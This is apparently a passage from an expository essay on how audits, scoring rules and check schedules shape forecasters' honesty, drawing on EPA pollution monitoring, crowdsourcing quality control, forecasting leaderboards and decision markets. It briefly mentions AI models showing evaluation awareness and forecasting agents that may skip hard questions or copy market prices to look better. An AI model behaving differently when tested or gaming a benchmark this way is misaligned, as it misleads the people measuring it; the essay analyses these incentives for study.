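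Concentrating checks makes the most sense when research is all or nothing, but honesty is usually a matter of degree. The consultant's exaggeration, b/(2a), is convex in the checking rate a. At a uniform 10% it is 0.10. With known rates of 15% and 5%, it is 0.07 on half of the questions and 0.20 on the others, or 0.13 on average. As long as the reports stay below 100%, a uniform rate gives the smallest average exaggeration. A checker who needs forecasters to do expensive research might therefore announce a crackdown, while one who mainly worries about shaded reports should spread its checks evenly.

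### Learning what goes unchecked

Even if the checker keeps its pattern secret, a forecaster can gradually learn it by seeing which answers get checked. If the check rate is 10%, the probability that 44 answers in a row go unchecked is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. A doctor who has made forecasts for 44 country patients and never heard of a visit has good reason to suspect that the nurse doesn't go there. If the doctor initially gave this a 5% chance, and otherwise expected a 10% check rate, the chance is now about 84%.

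Forecasters who share their observations learn sooner which questions get checked. Eleven doctors with four country patients each have as much evidence between them as one doctor with 44. Learning takes longer when the check rate is lower. At a rate of 5%, the probability that every answer goes unchecked falls to 1% after 90 answers. At a rate of 1%, this takes 459 answers.

But a low rate of checking can also be mistaken for no checking at all. If the nurse really does visit 1% of country patients, 64% of doctors will see no visit among their first 44 and may conclude that nobody is checking. A single visit would correct this mistake, if the doctors hear about it.

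The checker can slow forecasters from learning which questions get checked by paying everyone a lump sum at the end without revealing which answers it checked. But forecasters then lose feedback that might have improved their forecasting, and they have to trust that the checks took place.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

US air pollution monitoring provides field evidence on what people do when they know the date of a check. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed the limits face expensive controls. Many monitoring sites collect the particles on filters, which takes a lot of work in the field and the laboratory. The EPA therefore allowed many sites to run only once every six days, on dates it published before the start of each year. Like the doctor with the addresses, a polluter with this calendar can save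 its effort for the monitored days.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare the air near 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It stayed about the same across the five unmonitored days, then dropped on the sixth, when the monitors ran. Few other things follow a six-day cycle, so the pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring schedule.

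Zou's other comparisons support this explanation. There was no such gap near sites that monitored every day, or near sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Zou also looked at 490 site closures. The gap disappeared afterwards because pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have been running. It seems that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than just moving it to the other five.

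The gap averaged 1.6%, but it was more than 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and Zou detected none when the level had been far below it. Large gaps were also more common in places with many makers of wood products, who typically use only about 60% of their capacity and so have room to reschedule production. Local governments may also have contributed to the gap by issuing public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that cities were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day.

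The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) covers 2014 to 2020. A 2021 study of the gap prompted the review, according to Paul Bergstrand of that office in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026). The office found that pollution was about 9% higher when sites on a one-day-in-three schedule were offline, while its result for one-day-in-six sites was inconclusive. This is almost the reverse of Zou's result, in which the gap at one-day-in-three sites was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. Zou's result suggested that monitoring twice as often might largely solve the problem. That now looks less certain, though the two analyses cover different years and measure pollution differently, so it isn't clear which schedule leads to more gaming.

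The Inspector General's analysts also found that pollution was about 4% higher when daily sites were offline. Those sites have no scheduled days off, so the published calendar can't explain this. But the calendar could explain why more of the intermittent sites (35.7%) than the daily ones (3.6%) had significantly worse air when they were offline. The EPA Office of Inspector General says its analysis doesn't indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

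### Recognizing planted questions

Companies that pay people online to label data often plant some questions whose answers they already know, and reject workers who get too many of them wrong. Expert answers are expensive, so the company plants only a small number of questions and shows each one to many workers, whereas each ordinary question goes to only a few. Workers who compare the questions they were given can therefore identify the planted ones by how often they recur, even if they look exactly like the others.

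Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, simulated workers who could predict which questions would be checked. They used the records of a real job in which 230 workers gave 76,183 answers to 13,371 questions, 4.3% of which were planted to check accuracy. The simulation assumed that all the workers shared information and, once they had enough of it, spent time only on questions that were probably planted. By ignoring half of the questions, the workers saved about half of their time, while their accuracy in the company's checks fell by only about 4% and stayed above the 70% they needed to avoid rejection.

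Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues gave people a tool that flagged likely planted questions. The workers spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. They may have cared about doing the job well, or they may not have trusted the tool enough to risk missing a planted question. Checco and colleagues also expect the time saved to be negligible if only one in ten workers takes part.

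### Making checks harder to foresee

The most direct remedy is to draw the lottery after the forecaster has answered. The doctor submits a forecast for every patient, and only then does the nurse draw names from the full list, including patients in the countryside. Similarly, a labelling company could wait until the workers had finished, then ask an expert to answer a random sample of the ordinary questions. Nobody could tell in advance which questions would be checked, because the company wouldn't have chosen them yet. The draw would also give the company a fair sample of the workers' accuracy.

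But drawing questions afterwards lets the company check fewer responses with each expert answer. In the job that Checco and colleagues used, workers answered each planted question about 21 times on average, and each ordinary question five times. The company could therefore use an expert answer to check about 21 responses if it planted the question in advance, but only five if it drew the question afterwards.

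The answer must also still be available after the draw. The nurse can ask a patient about a relapse a month later, but air has to be sampled on the day. Monitoring agencies would therefore have to collect a sample every day and send a random one in six to the laboratory, which would save laboratory work but no trips to the site. Zou cites EPA estimates from 1993 that a site costs about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily, so the budget limits how much daily sampling an agency can do.

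An alternative is to draw the dates in advance and keep them secret. Zou doubts this would work for air monitoring, because the local governments that need to know the dates may be helping polluters respond to them. The EPA has taken a more limited step recommended by the Inspector General, giving the existing schedule only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories. However, as long as the dates follow a regular three-day or six-day cycle, anyone who knows one date can work out the rest.

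Secrecy also does little if polluters can watch the monitor while it runs. The Inspector General's report describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes and allegedly used them to adjust its emissions. Even perfectly random selection fails if the people being inspected operate the equipment. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas where clusters of monitors seemed to be shut down strategically when local governments expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

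Whenever the draw takes place, every category of question needs a check rate above zero. The nurse has to go to the countryside sometimes, even though each trip takes up the time of several city visits. A very low rate may not be enough, because at 1% the consultant would still report 100%, as with no checks. At that rate, the hospital would have to pay more than eight times the usual score to get the doctor to read a record that costs 0.004. It could also publish the number of checks in each category afterwards, so that a doctor who had seen no checks in 44 answers wouldn't assume there were none.

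Sometimes a checker must prepare the check before the forecaster answers, as with a planted question. The checker must then make the checked items indistinguishable from the rest. Testers face the same problem with AI models that show *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Even if planted questions match the others in wording and layout, workers can recognize them if they come up more often. The company can reduce this risk by planting more questions and using each one less often. In a simplified model of a 2,000-question job, Checco and colleagues found that workers who answered 30 questions each would recognize fewer than 20% of the planted questions a quarter of the way through, if planted questions made up more than 16% of the job. But experts would have to write several hundred questions, and the company would have to pay workers for answers it already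 had.

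## Choosing which questions to answer

So far, the doctor has had to give a forecast for every patient. Suppose the hospital now lets the doctor skip some forecasts and still pays something for each one skipped. *Selective participation* means choosing which questions to answer based on the score the forecaster expects on them.

### The entry rule

Let k be what the forecaster gets for abstaining, and e the effort of answering, measured in the same units as the score. An honest forecaster expects G(p) from a check, which happens with probability a, and otherwise gets the default payment c. Answering is worthwhile if

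a·G(p) + (1 − a)c − e > k.

Suppose the hospital checks 10% of forecasts, the default payment is zero, each forecast takes effort worth 0.004, and the hospital pays 0.08 for each patient the doctor skips. Then the doctor answers only when G(p) is above 0.84, which happens when the patient's risk is below 20% or above 80%. Answering is worth 0.087 for a patient with a 10% risk, but only 0.071 for a patient with a 50% risk. If the hospital raises the payment for skipping to 0.085, the doctor answers only when the risk is below 13% or above 87%.

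The hospital still gets honest forecasts, but none for the patients whose outcomes are hardest to predict, who may be the ones it most wanted to know about.

Switching to another strictly proper rule can move this gap, but it can't make only the uncertain forecasters answer, because the expected-score curve G always bends upwards. If a forecaster who believes 30% and another who believes 60% both do better by abstaining, then so does everyone in between.

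The default payment affects whether an honest forecaster reports at all, though not what they report. With k back at 0.08, a default payment of just over 0.01 would make it worthwhile to answer for every patient, but it would also reward entering 50% for every patient without opening any records.

### Average scores

Forecasting sites rarely pay people to abstain, but ranking forecasters by their average score has much the same effect, because skipping a question leaves the average unchanged. Sempere and Lawsen consider a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16, who improves that average only when the penalty on a new answer is below 0.16. On a question with probability q, even a forecaster who knows q exactly expects a penalty of q(1 − q), which equals 0.16 at 20% and 80% and is higher in between. Sempere and Lawsen therefore conclude that this forecaster should skip every question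 with a probability between 20% and 80%.

If the forecaster's average penalty is 0.16, answering with a forecast between 40% and 60% is certain to make it worse. A forecast of 45%, for example, brings a penalty of 0.20 if the answer is No and 0.30 if it is Yes. A forecast of 30% improves the average if the answer is No, with a penalty of 0.09, but brings a penalty of 0.49 if it is Yes. The expected penalty is 0.21, which is still worse than the average.

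The rule also excludes more questions each time the forecaster applies it. A forecaster whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and who answers every question in the first season, has an expected average score of 0.167. If this person then skips every question expected to worsen that average, the second season includes only beliefs below 21% or above 79%, and the average falls to 0.091. Applying the rule again leaves only beliefs below 10% or above 90%, and the average falls to 0.047. By the third season, the forecaster has learned nothing but appears more than three times as accurate.

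Differences in difficulty between questions can easily outweigh differences in skill between forecasters. Paleka and colleagues compare coin-toss questions with questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who knows only how often the rare events happen gets an average penalty of 0.0475 on them. A forecaster with real insight into the coin tosses might reduce the penalty on those from 0.25 to 0.15. If each answered only one kind of question, the first would look better, with less than a third of the second's penalty.

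It is less clear how much forecasters do this. *An IRT forecasting model*, a paper on measuring forecasters' expertise, says it is safe to assume that people favour questions that seem easy or fall within their own field, and that this typically makes them look more expert than they are. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about motives, and people might also pick questions because they find them interesting.

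### Summed scores and the crowd

Adding up scores instead of averaging them changes the incentive. If a site added up Brier penalties, the best strategy would be to answer nothing. Summing therefore needs a score that is zero for a skipped question and has an expected value of at least zero for an honest answer. Metaculus' *Baseline score* works this way. A forecast of 50% scores zero, and a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, so someone who believes 80% expects 28 points. A coin-flip question no longer lowers a forecaster's result, but it doesn't raise it either. Someone who wants a high total should answer as many questions as possible, starting with the near-certainties.

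Metaculus acknowledges that a forecaster could also earn a high total Baseline score just by copying the site's Community Prediction at all times. An earlier points system also rewarded volume. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site, judged that a new user could reach the top 100 under that system within a few months by entering the community median on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters had done worse per question than the community prediction. Copying can make the crowd slower to react to news, because people who copy tend not to come back and update their forecasts.

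A *relative score* measures how much better a forecaster did than the crowd. Suppose the crowd's forecast is q, and a forecaster believes p and reports it. The forecaster expects to beat the crowd's Brier score by

(p − q)².

There is no longer a dip at 50%. A forecaster who believes 50% when the crowd says 30% expects to gain 0.04, while one who believes 95% when the crowd says 90% expects to gain only 0.0025. If the site adds up these gains and counts a skipped question as zero, a forecaster does best by answering every question where the expected gain is worth the effort.

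Cultivate Labs builds the software behind Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. In reply to criticism of those sites, one of its developers, writing as BenRoesch, argued that relative scores lead forecasters to choose the questions where they think they can improve the crowd's forecast, "which is exactly what we want." On this view, forecasters don't need to be made to answer every question, and they gain nothing by copying the crowd, since skipping the question gives the same result.

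This holds if the site *sums* the relative scores. If it averages them, a forecaster should skip any question that offers a smaller gain than usual. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows it won't happen. Cultivate's sites add the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles the Brier score, so reporting 0% gains 0.005. (Sempere and Lawsen put the gain at 0.00125, which matches neither version of the score.) Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters beat the crowd by 0.05 or more on average. Answering would lower such a forecaster's average, so they would skip the question even though they know the answer and the crowd doesn't.

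The forecaster also has to choose questions on which they are more accurate than the crowd. If the true probability is t, the expected gain is (t − q)² − (t − p)², which is positive only when the forecaster's p is closer to t than the crowd's q is. Forecasters who trust their own judgement too much will seek out the questions where they disagree most with the crowd, which may be the ones where they are most mistaken.

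A forecaster who copies the crowd's forecast can beat the crowd's score, depending on how the site defines that score. Sempere and Lawsen assume that it is the average of everyone's scores. Suppose one person says 40% and another says 80%. If the event happens, their penalties are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20, while someone who copies the crowd's average of 60% gets 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the average penalty is 0.40 and the copier gets 0.36. The copier beats the crowd by 0.04 either way. In general, the copier's guaranteed gain is the variance of the crowd's forecasts, so copying gains the most on the questions where people disagree most.

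However, *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives a formula for Cultivate's score that subtracts the *median* penalty. On a yes-or-no question with an odd number of forecasters, the median penalty is the penalty of the median forecast, so copying that forecast gains nothing. BenRoesch was therefore right about copying if the crowd's forecast means the median.

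Metaculus has tried both kinds of comparison. It used to score tournaments relative to the median forecast, which usually scores better than most of the individual forecasters behind it. Metaculus reports that this demoralized many users and put them off tournaments. The *peer score* that replaced it compares each forecaster with the average of everyone else's scores, so the scores on each question average zero. But the Community Prediction gets a positive peer score on average, so forecasters can gain by copying it. Many tournament questions therefore hide it for an initial period.

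An average is also easier to manipulate. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and uses them to enter bad forecasts on the questions the real account has answered. If four other people have an average penalty of 0.20, one puppet with a penalty of 1 raises the average to 0.36.

### What the choice of questions reveals

If good and bad forecasters choose questions differently, their choices may be evidence of skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) tested this in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* with a psychometric model, the kind of statistical model examiners use to estimate pupils' ability from their answers. They extended an existing model of forecasts to include which questions each person chose, and compared it with a simpler one. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, and the model estimated ability better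 when it used the choices as well as the forecasts.

So selective participation can be informative, although the theorems about average scores might suggest that it only distorts the record. But the result concerns how many questions people answered, which may reflect enthusiasm as much as judgement. Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could also give people a reason to participate, but if a site treats answering many questions as a sign of skill, unskilled forecasters will start answering more. In *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, Sempere warns more generally that rewarding activity because it goes along with accuracy is likely to break the link between them.

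Financial analysts also choose what to forecast, and their incentives depend on whether the news is good. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, studied 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, who together covered 3,774 companies. Analysts tended to start covering a company when they had favourable information about it and to drop it when they had unfavourable information, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). Return on equity, a measure of profitability, was higher for newly added companies than for those the analysts already covered, lower for dropped companies, and lowest for companies that no analyst in the sample covered.

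Suppose five analysts expect a company's earnings to change by −10%, −5%, 0%, 5% and 10%. If the two pessimists stop covering the company, the average published forecast rises from 0% to 5%, although nobody has misreported anything. The Brier score gives confident pessimists and confident optimists equal reason to speak up, but pessimistic analysts have less reason to do so than optimistic ones. Any investor might buy a stock that an analyst recommends, but only those who already own it can easily act on advice to sell. *Finding diamonds in the rough*, a later study of companies that report losses, adds that analysts who publish unfavourable forecasts may lose access to a company's management, and their employers may lose investment banking business.

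Analysts who kept covering a company also took longer to downgrade it than to upgrade it. The median time between ratings was 127 days for downgrades and 98 days for upgrades. None of this proves that analysts were hiding what they knew, since they might have been waiting for confirmation, or might have dropped a company because clients had lost interest in it. But in either case, investors who relied on the remaining forecasts would get an overly optimistic picture.

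### Compulsory questions and coverage rules

The simplest remedy is to make everyone answer every question. Sempere recommends this to stop people from picking easy questions, but volunteers may then leave. BenRoesch said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem for Cultivate than which questions they picked.

Requiring forecasters to answer questions is more practical in AI benchmarks, because software can answer 500 of them without getting tired or bored. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare language models with human forecasters, releases 500 questions every two weeks. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, a model needs forecasts on 95% of them to appear on the leaderboard.

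A forecaster that has to answer every question can still copy someone else's forecast. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and other forecasting sites, and many of the models are given the current market forecast before they answer. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculated in August 2026 that submitting the price shown would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries on market questions.

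Some benchmarks allow more unanswered questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) averages the Brier score over only the questions on which an AI agent gave a valid forecast. Suppose an agent expects a score of 0.10 on each of 90 questions and 0.25 on each of ten coin flips. If it fails to give valid answers on the coin flips, intentionally or not, its expected average improves from 0.115 to 0.10.

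Tournaments can also reward coverage by summing scores. In Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, the winner answered 288 of the 297 questions. Two bots had averages good enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st because they had answered only 137 and 51. Metaculus ranks by the sum because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. But the sum also penalizes bots that forecast well but answer fewer questions. The fifth-place bot had almost exactly the same average as the second-place bot, but it had answered 228 questions and the second-place bot had answered 290.

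Metaculus has two general leaderboards: one sums baseline scores to reward people who answer many questions, and the other averages peer scores to recognize people who research a few in depth. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the average weights each forecast in proportion to how long it stood, and a special rule applies to anyone whose total coverage is equivalent to fewer than 30 full questions.

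### Filling in skipped questions

Organizers can also *impute* a forecast by filling in a number m for each question a forecaster skipped and scoring it. Skipping is then the same as reporting m, and an honest answer scores better by (p − m)² on average. A forecaster with accurate beliefs therefore gains nothing by skipping except saved effort.

When a forecaster skips a question, ForecastBench fills in 50%. Sempere suggests filling in the community median instead. This gives the same incentive as summing relative scores, but it may feel different to forecasters, because someone who leaves a bad community forecast uncorrected gets a worse score rather than just missing a gain.

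Schuler and colleagues would go further and give the worst possible score for every day without a forecast, to encourage early forecasts. This table shows how much a forecaster lowers the Brier penalty, on average, by answering honestly instead of skipping. For the first rule, it compares the penalty with the average the forecaster would keep by skipping.

| How a skipped question counts | Belief 50%, crowd 30% | Belief 95%, crowd 90% |
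|---|---|---|
| Left out of an average of 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| As a forecast of 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| As the crowd's forecast | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| As the worst possible forecast | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Of the three ways to score a skipped question, only filling in the crowd's forecast gives forecasters a larger reward for answering where they have more to add. Filling in 50% removes the reason to avoid questions that are close to coin flips but gives no reason to work on them. Assigning the worst possible score gets people to answer everything, but the results no longer measure accuracy well. A perfect forecaster who skipped more than a quarter of the questions would rank below someone who entered 50% on all of them.

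Researchers who analyse old tournaments also have to decide how to treat unanswered questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) counts them as average performance. This is a cautious choice for estimating skill because it pulls people with few answers towards the average. But if forecasters knew about the rule in advance, they would have a reason to skip questions on which they expected to do worse than average.

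### Adjusting for difficulty

Instead of filling gaps, an evaluator can allow for how hard each question was. ForecastBench does this with an adjusted Brier score, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out:

adjusted score = Brier score − γᵢ + γ̄.

Here γᵢ is the estimated difficulty of question i, and γ̄ is a reference level. Suppose the reference level is 0.11, a hard question has γᵢ = 0.20, and an easy one has γᵢ = 0.02. The adjustment changes a penalty of 0.16 on the hard question to 0.07 and a penalty of 0.03 on the easy one to 0.12, so the forecaster who answered the hard question now ranks higher. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted the adjusted scores to a scale where higher is better.

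For market questions, ForecastBench uses the market's Brier score as the measure of difficulty. For questions generated from data such as share prices, it uses a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's ability. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler adjustment, subtracting the average Brier score of the systems that answered each question. This works less well if weak systems skip the hard questions, because the strong systems are then compared only with each other on those questions.

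In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, Dominus reports, rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, against 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. But the adjusted score is still an average of relative scores, so it favours forecasters who answer only where their advantage is greatest. Dominus found that on ForecastBench this would mean choosing uncertain questions. When the market's penalty was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher, so forecasters did better relative to the market on questions where the market did worse. The adjustment could therefore reward forecasters for seeking out the uncertain questions that a plain average rewards them for avoiding.

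The 95% coverage rule leaves the models little room to gain by choosing which questions to answer. The human forecasters on the leaderboard answered a different set of questions, but Dominus estimated that this difference changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006, compared with their lead of 0.0173 over the market.

A larger worry is that the humans made their forecasts in July 2024, and newer models have answered none of the same questions. ForecastBench compares the two groups through older models that share questions with both. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that this is extrapolation, not a head-to-head comparison. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells forecasts by people like those on the leaderboard, but Bastani and colleagues also acknowledge that rankings become less certain when forecasters share few questions.

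Metaculus avoided the problem in its spring 2026 tournament by comparing its professional forecasters with the bots only on the 99 questions that both groups received, which meant it did not need to adjust for difficulty. The team of bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 below to 2.37 above, so 99 questions were too few to show which team was better.

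## When the report itself changes the chance of a check

A forecaster who has to answer every question can still influence which answers get checked if the checker reacts to the forecasts. Most overseers do, since they look into whatever seems surprising or important. Suppose the nurse now visits every patient to whom the doctor gives a relapse risk of 80% or more, and a random tenth of the others. This makes medical sense because the patients most at risk get a visit, but it also makes the probability of a check a function a(r) of the doctor's own report r.

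### Avoiding checks and attracting them

A doctor who believes p and reports r expects

a(r)[G(p) − (r − p)²] + (1 − a(r))c.

The default payment c now affects the best report, because the report changes how likely the doctor is to receive c instead of a score.

If unchecked answers earn full marks (c = 1), the doctor wants to avoid checks. For a patient with a 90% risk, an honest report leads to a certain check and an expected score of 0.91. A report of 79% leads to a check one time in ten, so the doctor expects 0.1 × 0.898 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.99. The doctor must be more than 99.5% sure of a relapse before an honest report has a higher expected score than a report of 79%. The nurse will therefore hear about almost none of the high-risk patients.

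If unchecked answers earn nothing (c = 0), the doctor wants checks. For a patient with a 50% risk, an honest report earns 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 on average, while a report of 80% earns 0.75 − 0.09 = 0.66. Even a doctor who is certain that a patient will stay well expects 0.36 from reporting 80% and only 0.10 from reporting 0%. So the doctor reports exactly 80% for every patient with a risk below 80%, and the nurse has to visit everyone.

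A default payment somewhere in between doesn't solve the problem. If a(r) changes smoothly, moving the report slightly away from the truth changes the expected payment at a rate of

a′(p)[G(p) − c].

This is zero only if the check probability is flat at that point, or if c equals G(p), so that the doctor doesn't mind whether a check happens. But G(p) ranges from 0.75 to 1 depending on the patient, so a single number c can't equal it for every patient.

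### Dividing by the check probability

*Inverse-probability payment* removes the incentive. When a check occurs, the hospital pays the score divided by a(r), and otherwise it pays nothing. The doctor then expects

a(r) × [G(p) − (r − p)²] / a(r) = G(p) − (r − p)²,

which is what an ordinary quadratic score would give if the hospital checked every answer. For the patient with a 50% risk, an honest report now has a one-in-ten chance of earning ten times the score, or 0.75 on average, and a report of 80% still earns 0.66. For the patient with a 90% risk, honesty earns 0.91 and a report of 79% earns 0.898.

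This works only if every report has some chance of a check and the checker knows that chance. An inspector who follows hunches can't know it. Suppose the true rate for some reports is 10%, but the hospital estimates it as 5% half the time and 15% the other half. It then multiplies scores by 20 or by 6.7, which averages 13.3 instead of 10. Reports in that range score a third too much on average, so the doctor has a reason to move forecasts into it. To avoid this, the hospital should fix a(r) before any forecasts arrive and choose the patients by lottery. The rate for a given report must also be the same whether or not the patient relapses, or the incentive from outcome-dependent resolution returns.

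This method requires large payments when checks are rare. At a check rate of 1%, a score of 0.91 becomes a payment of 91. The hospital could shrink all its payments by the same factor, but this would also shrink the reward for being careful.

Rare large payments also appeal less to cautious people. A cautious doctor might value money by the square root of the amount. For the patient with a 50% risk, an honest report is worth an average of 0.27 to this doctor, because it pays nothing nine times out of ten. A report of 80% always pays something and is worth an average of 0.79. The doctor will therefore report 80%, unless the hospital pays in lottery tickets for a fixed prize.

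### Forecasts that decide what happens

The idea of dividing by a probability comes from research on decisions. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, consider someone who asks an expert how each action would turn out, then uses the answers to choose an action. A television network might ask how likely each of two new shows is to get ten million viewers. Only one show can air in the slot, so the network can score only one of the forecasts, and the forecasts determine which one.

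*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which a decision maker picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% for the first action and 25% for the second. If the expert is honest, the decision maker picks the first action, and the expert's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the expert says the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the second, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The lie goes undetected because the first action is never tried.

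Chen and Kash prove that a strictly proper payment exists if every action always has some chance of being chosen. Their general formula divides part of the score by the probability of the chosen action. They also show that none exists if the expert can, without affecting the decision, change the forecast for an action that has no chance of being chosen. Boeken and colleagues credit the simpler version, which divides the whole score, to *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* by Chen, Kash and colleagues.

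In a *decision market*, traders take turns to update the forecasts for each action, and the decision maker acts on the final ones. Each trader earns the improvement in the score for the chosen action. Chen and Kash repeat an example by Othman and Sandholm, who first studied these decision rules. The market gives the first action an 80% chance of success and the second a 30% chance, and a trader believes that the true chances are 80% and 75%. If the trader corrects 30% to 75%, the decision maker still picks the first action, and the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader says 81% instead, the decision maker picks the second action, and the trader expects to earn 0.20. (Chen and Kash give about 0.15, but the scoring rule they state gives 0.20.)

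Now suppose both actions have some chance of being taken, and the market divides each payment by the probability of the chosen action. The trader expects 0.2025 from saying 75% and 0.1989 from saying 81%, so honesty is better. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that, in general, the trader expects as much from this market as from a separate, strictly proper market for each action.

But the decision maker must sometimes take an action that looks worse. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) lists loans and construction projects among the decisions where such schemes are hard to use. A bank would have to lend at random to some people it expected to default. This is much less of a problem for someone who only wants to check forecasts, since the hospital loses only an hour if the nurse visits a patient who turns out to be fine.

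A decision maker who refuses to randomize can't get as much information from an expert. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a firm that always follows its expert's recommendation. If the firm pays a quadratic score, the expert does best by recommending whichever action is easiest to predict. Recommending an action that is certain to fail earns the full score of 1, while recommending a better action with ten equally likely results earns 0.1. They prove that the firm can reward a good recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected value, but not any further detail about what might happen. The firm does this essentially by offering the expert shares in the project.

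Boeken and colleagues also describe a payment that doesn't require anyone to know the check probabilities. The doctor has a reason to avoid or attract checks because even an honest forecast has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which differs between patients. If the hospital could remove that part, only (r − p)² would remain. One patient's outcome isn't enough to do this, but two are. Suppose the doctor gives a single forecast r for two patients with the same risk, whose outcomes y₁ and y₂ are independent. The hospital charges

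(y₁ − r)(y₂ − r),

which averages (p − r)². If the hospital charges nothing when the nurse doesn't visit, an honest doctor expects a penalty of zero with or without a visit, and no other report can do better. The difficulty is finding pairs of patients who really do have the same risk.

### Checking bigger claims more often

Some checks can't hurt an honest person. For example, a retest that always gives the same score can't hurt a student who knows their exam score and reports it truthfully. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) use this in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* to design checks that depend on the report. In their model, students take an exam at home and report their scores, between 0 and 1. They want high grades and can lie freely, but the teacher can call some of them in to retake the exam under supervision.

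Meir and colleagues require that honesty is always a best strategy, that honest students never get less than their true score, and that no grade falls below −ξ, where ξ is the largest allowed penalty. Their mechanism has a cutoff γ. A student who reports γ or less gets γ without a check. The teacher checks a student who reports a higher score r with probability

(r − γ) / (r + ξ).

The student gets r if there is no check or if the check confirms the report. A student caught lying gets −ξ.

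With a cutoff of 0.5 and no grades below zero (ξ = 0), the teacher checks a report of 0.8 with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A student who falsely reports 0.8 goes unchecked 62.5% of the time, so their expected grade is 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. A false report of 1 has a 50% chance of a check and also earns 0.5 on average. Any student can get 0.5 by reporting a low score, so lying gains nothing. Allowing a penalty of 1 reduces the check probability for a report of 0.8 to 0.3/1.8, or about 17%, and leaves the liar's expected grade at 0.5.

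The mechanism needs fewer checks because it gives weak students γ even if their true score is lower. If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cutoff of 0.5 with no penalty requires checking about 15% of students and raises the average grade by 0.125. Scores on a real exam tend to bunch together, which helps. Using the distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that checking 20% of students would keep the average inflation below 5% of the grade.

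No mechanism that meets their requirements can do better on both counts. If the most a liar can expect from such a mechanism is γ, honest students must expect at least γ, or they would lie, so the mechanism inflates weak students' grades at least as much as the cutoff mechanism does. A student who honestly reports r and isn't checked must get at least r, so a liar who reports r expects at least (1 − q)r − qξ, where q is the probability of checking someone who reports r. This can't exceed γ, so q ≥ (r − γ)/(r + ξ), which is the cutoff mechanism's check probability.

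### When a check only gives a noisy answer

The cutoff mechanism won't work for the doctor, because a single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 80% was honest. The same problem arises with students whose performance varies from day to day, since an honest student might do badly on the retest. The teacher could give the students who are checked a proper score and everyone else the grade they reported, but Meir and colleagues show that this keeps students honest only if the teacher checks all of them.

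Suppose a student who reports r and gets s on the retest receives 2sr − r². An honest student whose average score is t expects t² from a check and t without one, so a check costs t − t². If the student reports slightly more than t, the unchecked grade rises, which is worth 1 − q(t) per unit of exaggeration, where q(t) is the check probability. To cancel this gain, the check probability has to rise with the report at a rate of

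q′(t) = (1 − q(t)) / (t − t²).

The solutions have the form 1 − q(t) = C(1 − t)/t, where C is a constant. If C is above zero, the right-hand side exceeds 1 for small enough t, which is impossible for a probability. So C must be zero, and the teacher has to check everyone.

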